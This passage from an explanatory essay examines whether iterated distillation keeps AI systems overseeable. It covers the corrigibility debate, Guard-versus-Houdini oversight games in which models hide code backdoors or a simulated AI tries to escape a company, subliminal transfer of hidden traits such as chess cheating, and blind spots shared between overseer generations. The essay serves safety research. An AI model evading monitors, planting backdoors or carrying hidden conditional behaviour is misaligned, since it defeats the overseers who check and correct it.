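Yudkowsky disputes the first intuition as well. He agrees that corrigibility probably has a simpler core than all of human value, but thinks training on examples labelled by people is very unlikely to find it. He considers deference unnatural because nearly any detailed way of thinking tends to lead an agent away from it. Christiano separates the question of how easily an agent can learn to be corrigible from the question of whether people can combine several corrigible agents without creating new incorrigible optimization. He finds the second question tricky and said he would be very happy if it were the only one they disagreed about.

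Dividing an inspection into small questions makes corrigibility harder to learn. Christiano ran a contest for criticisms of his approach and, according to *Prize for probable problems*, awarded $5,000 for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. An assistant that sees only a short question about a date format has little chance to learn when people would want it to stop and ask. If the human also sees only such pieces, the training may contain few examples of the caution that is supposed to keep each successive agent trustworthy.

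Zhu reports that Christiano considers a deeper understanding of corrigibility one of the most important goals of his programme. Christiano also accepts that agents may be unable to learn corrigibility safely, or that it may not be robust. Either problem would make him far more pessimistic about the whole approach.

### Oversight across a gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models supervise stronger ones. They set up four games between a Guard, which tries to maintain oversight, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one hostile player among them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two models that defend opposite answers. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program that the Guard reviews. In Wargames, a simulated AI system tries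 to escape from a fictional company over five turns while a monitor tries to stop it.

The results give every model an Elo rating for each role. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its rating from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers.

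Judges with more general ability did better in Debate, and monitors with more did better in Wargames, but the Houdinis' results hardly changed with ability in either game. In Mafia both sides improved with ability, and the villagers improved faster. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the Houdini more than the reviewer. Stronger Houdinis did better there because they more often produced a working backdoor, but they were no more likely to get a working backdoor past the reviewer. Engels and colleagues note that many of these backdoors would be obvious to a person and that real attacks can extend over several files.

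They also estimated how often oversight succeeds when each supervised model becomes the next supervisor. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of steps for each game, the whole chain succeeds an estimated 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, so the 51.7% is less impressive than it seems.

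Dividing a gap into smaller steps makes each step easier but adds steps that all have to succeed. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, the final Houdini has 500 points more general ability than the first Guard and a game rating 300 points higher. With the same slope for both sides, the formula gives these results.

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
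|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 10 | 70% | 3% |

Ten small steps are therefore much worse than two large ones here, so a developer can't assume that smaller rounds of distillation are always safer. More steps help when the game strongly favours the Guard, but the calculations suggest that one step is best when the game favours the Houdini at equal ability.

These games leave out amplification, the central part of Christiano's method. Each Guard works without the large team of copies that an amplified overseer would have, so the experiments resemble A supervising D more than Amplifyᴴ(A) supervising D. The Houdinis also misbehave because they are instructed to, and the Guards don't train them. The calculation treats the steps as independent, though Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may affect each other. The percentages therefore don't estimate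 how often iterated distillation would fail.

By the Elo formula, an overseer needs a lead of about 800 points to lose only 1% of the time. If D were 400 points ahead of A in the skills that matter, amplification would have to add about 1,200 points to A, and the same again in every round. Engels and colleagues also give a formula for how long control lasts if the danger recurs at regular intervals. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of still having control falls to a half after 69 intervals.

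### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation might also carry a flaw from A to D without any sign of it in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format, then train a student model on the rest, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats.

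In the original experiments, a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. If teacher and student start with the same weights, under suitable conditions training the student on *any* of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the two must start from the same weights, because a preference changes the numbers the teacher generates in an essentially arbitrary way, and only a student with the same internal structure can pick up the preference from those changes.

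Newer results suggest that a shared start makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small Pythia models on filtered numbers. They counted a student as affected if it named the teacher's animal with higher probability than every comparison student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers.

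| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The number of affected students was well above chance in every row. The effect also passed between Pythia and another model family, OLMo, though it appeared in only 14% of students. Some unrelated pairs showed large effects, and the biggest rise in the last row was 61 points.

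Researchers disagree about how fragile the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the network, a common shortcut called LoRA, and not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it when training all the weights, but in a model more than forty times smaller than Nief and colleagues' main Qwen model. The effect also depended on context. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when given the same standard opening instruction as in training, but in only 13% without it, close to the 9% of an untrained model. An inspector who tested D in an unfamiliar setting could therefore miss a trait that would appear in D's ordinary work.

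A fondness for wolves would do little harm in an update agent, but a teacher can pass on more complicated traits in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of questions with such names, and never on questions with men's names or no names. They also made a teacher cheat at computer chess. A student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students always showed the trait less strongly than their teachers, and some transfers required the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, not just the words it chose.

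The French example is more worrying for an overseer, because the student learned a rule that applies only under a certain condition. If A had a habit of approving flawed updates from one supplier, D might pick up part of that habit from verdicts on other suppliers, and someone could read every verdict in the training data without finding anything wrong.

How far this applies to D depends first on how the developer builds it. If D starts from A's network, or from the base model that A started from, it meets the condition under which the effect is strongest. Some of Tang and colleagues' experiments also resemble training on approval, because the student writes the text and the teacher grades it. The preference passed to the student in fewer training steps this way than through number lists. But the teacher's grades were probabilities for every possible next word, which carry far more information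 than a single rating for a decision about an update.

The teachers also differ from an amplified overseer. Each teacher was a single model with a trait that researchers had deliberately given it. D would learn from verdicts that a human reached with the help of many copies of A, and the human's involvement might dilute any trait carried in A's answers. But any trait still present in A would be one that earlier inspections had missed.

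Testing the teacher doesn't fully predict what the student will learn. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference by training them on documents. When the relevant sentences were moved from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers were about as biased as before but passed on much less of the bias. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher has. An overseer that searched D only for A's known faults might look for the wrong fault.

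Examining what training changed may be easier. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait by comparing the update to the student's weights with directions in the base model that correspond to particular words. The method doesn't need the training data or a second model to interpret the result. It has worked on LoRA updates, but a full round of distillation would change the weights much more. A tendency to overlook one kind of security hole is also harder to look for than a word such as "owl".

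### Blind spots shared between generations

D can also learn to overlook what A overlooks. If copies of A never notice that two functions handle long dates differently, the overseer will approve updates with that fault, and D will learn from those approvals to accept them. The next overseer will then consist largely of agents that have learned to accept the same fault.

If each overseer had an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, the flaw would survive ten rounds only about once in a thousand times. But if all ten overseers share a blind spot that hides the flaw, it survives every time, and the record contains ten clean inspections. The third guarantee would rule this out, but a developer can't confirm that it holds by asking the same line of agents.

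The developer could bring in inspectors from a different base model with different training data. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that hidden traits would pass to these inspectors much less strongly, though their experiments measured preferences and not the ability to find faults. The inspectors might also make different mistakes. The developer could use them alongside inspectors that share D's internal layers and investigate whenever the two kinds disagree. But the inductive argument covers only agents descended from the first trusted one, so people would need a separate reason to trust the outside inspectors.
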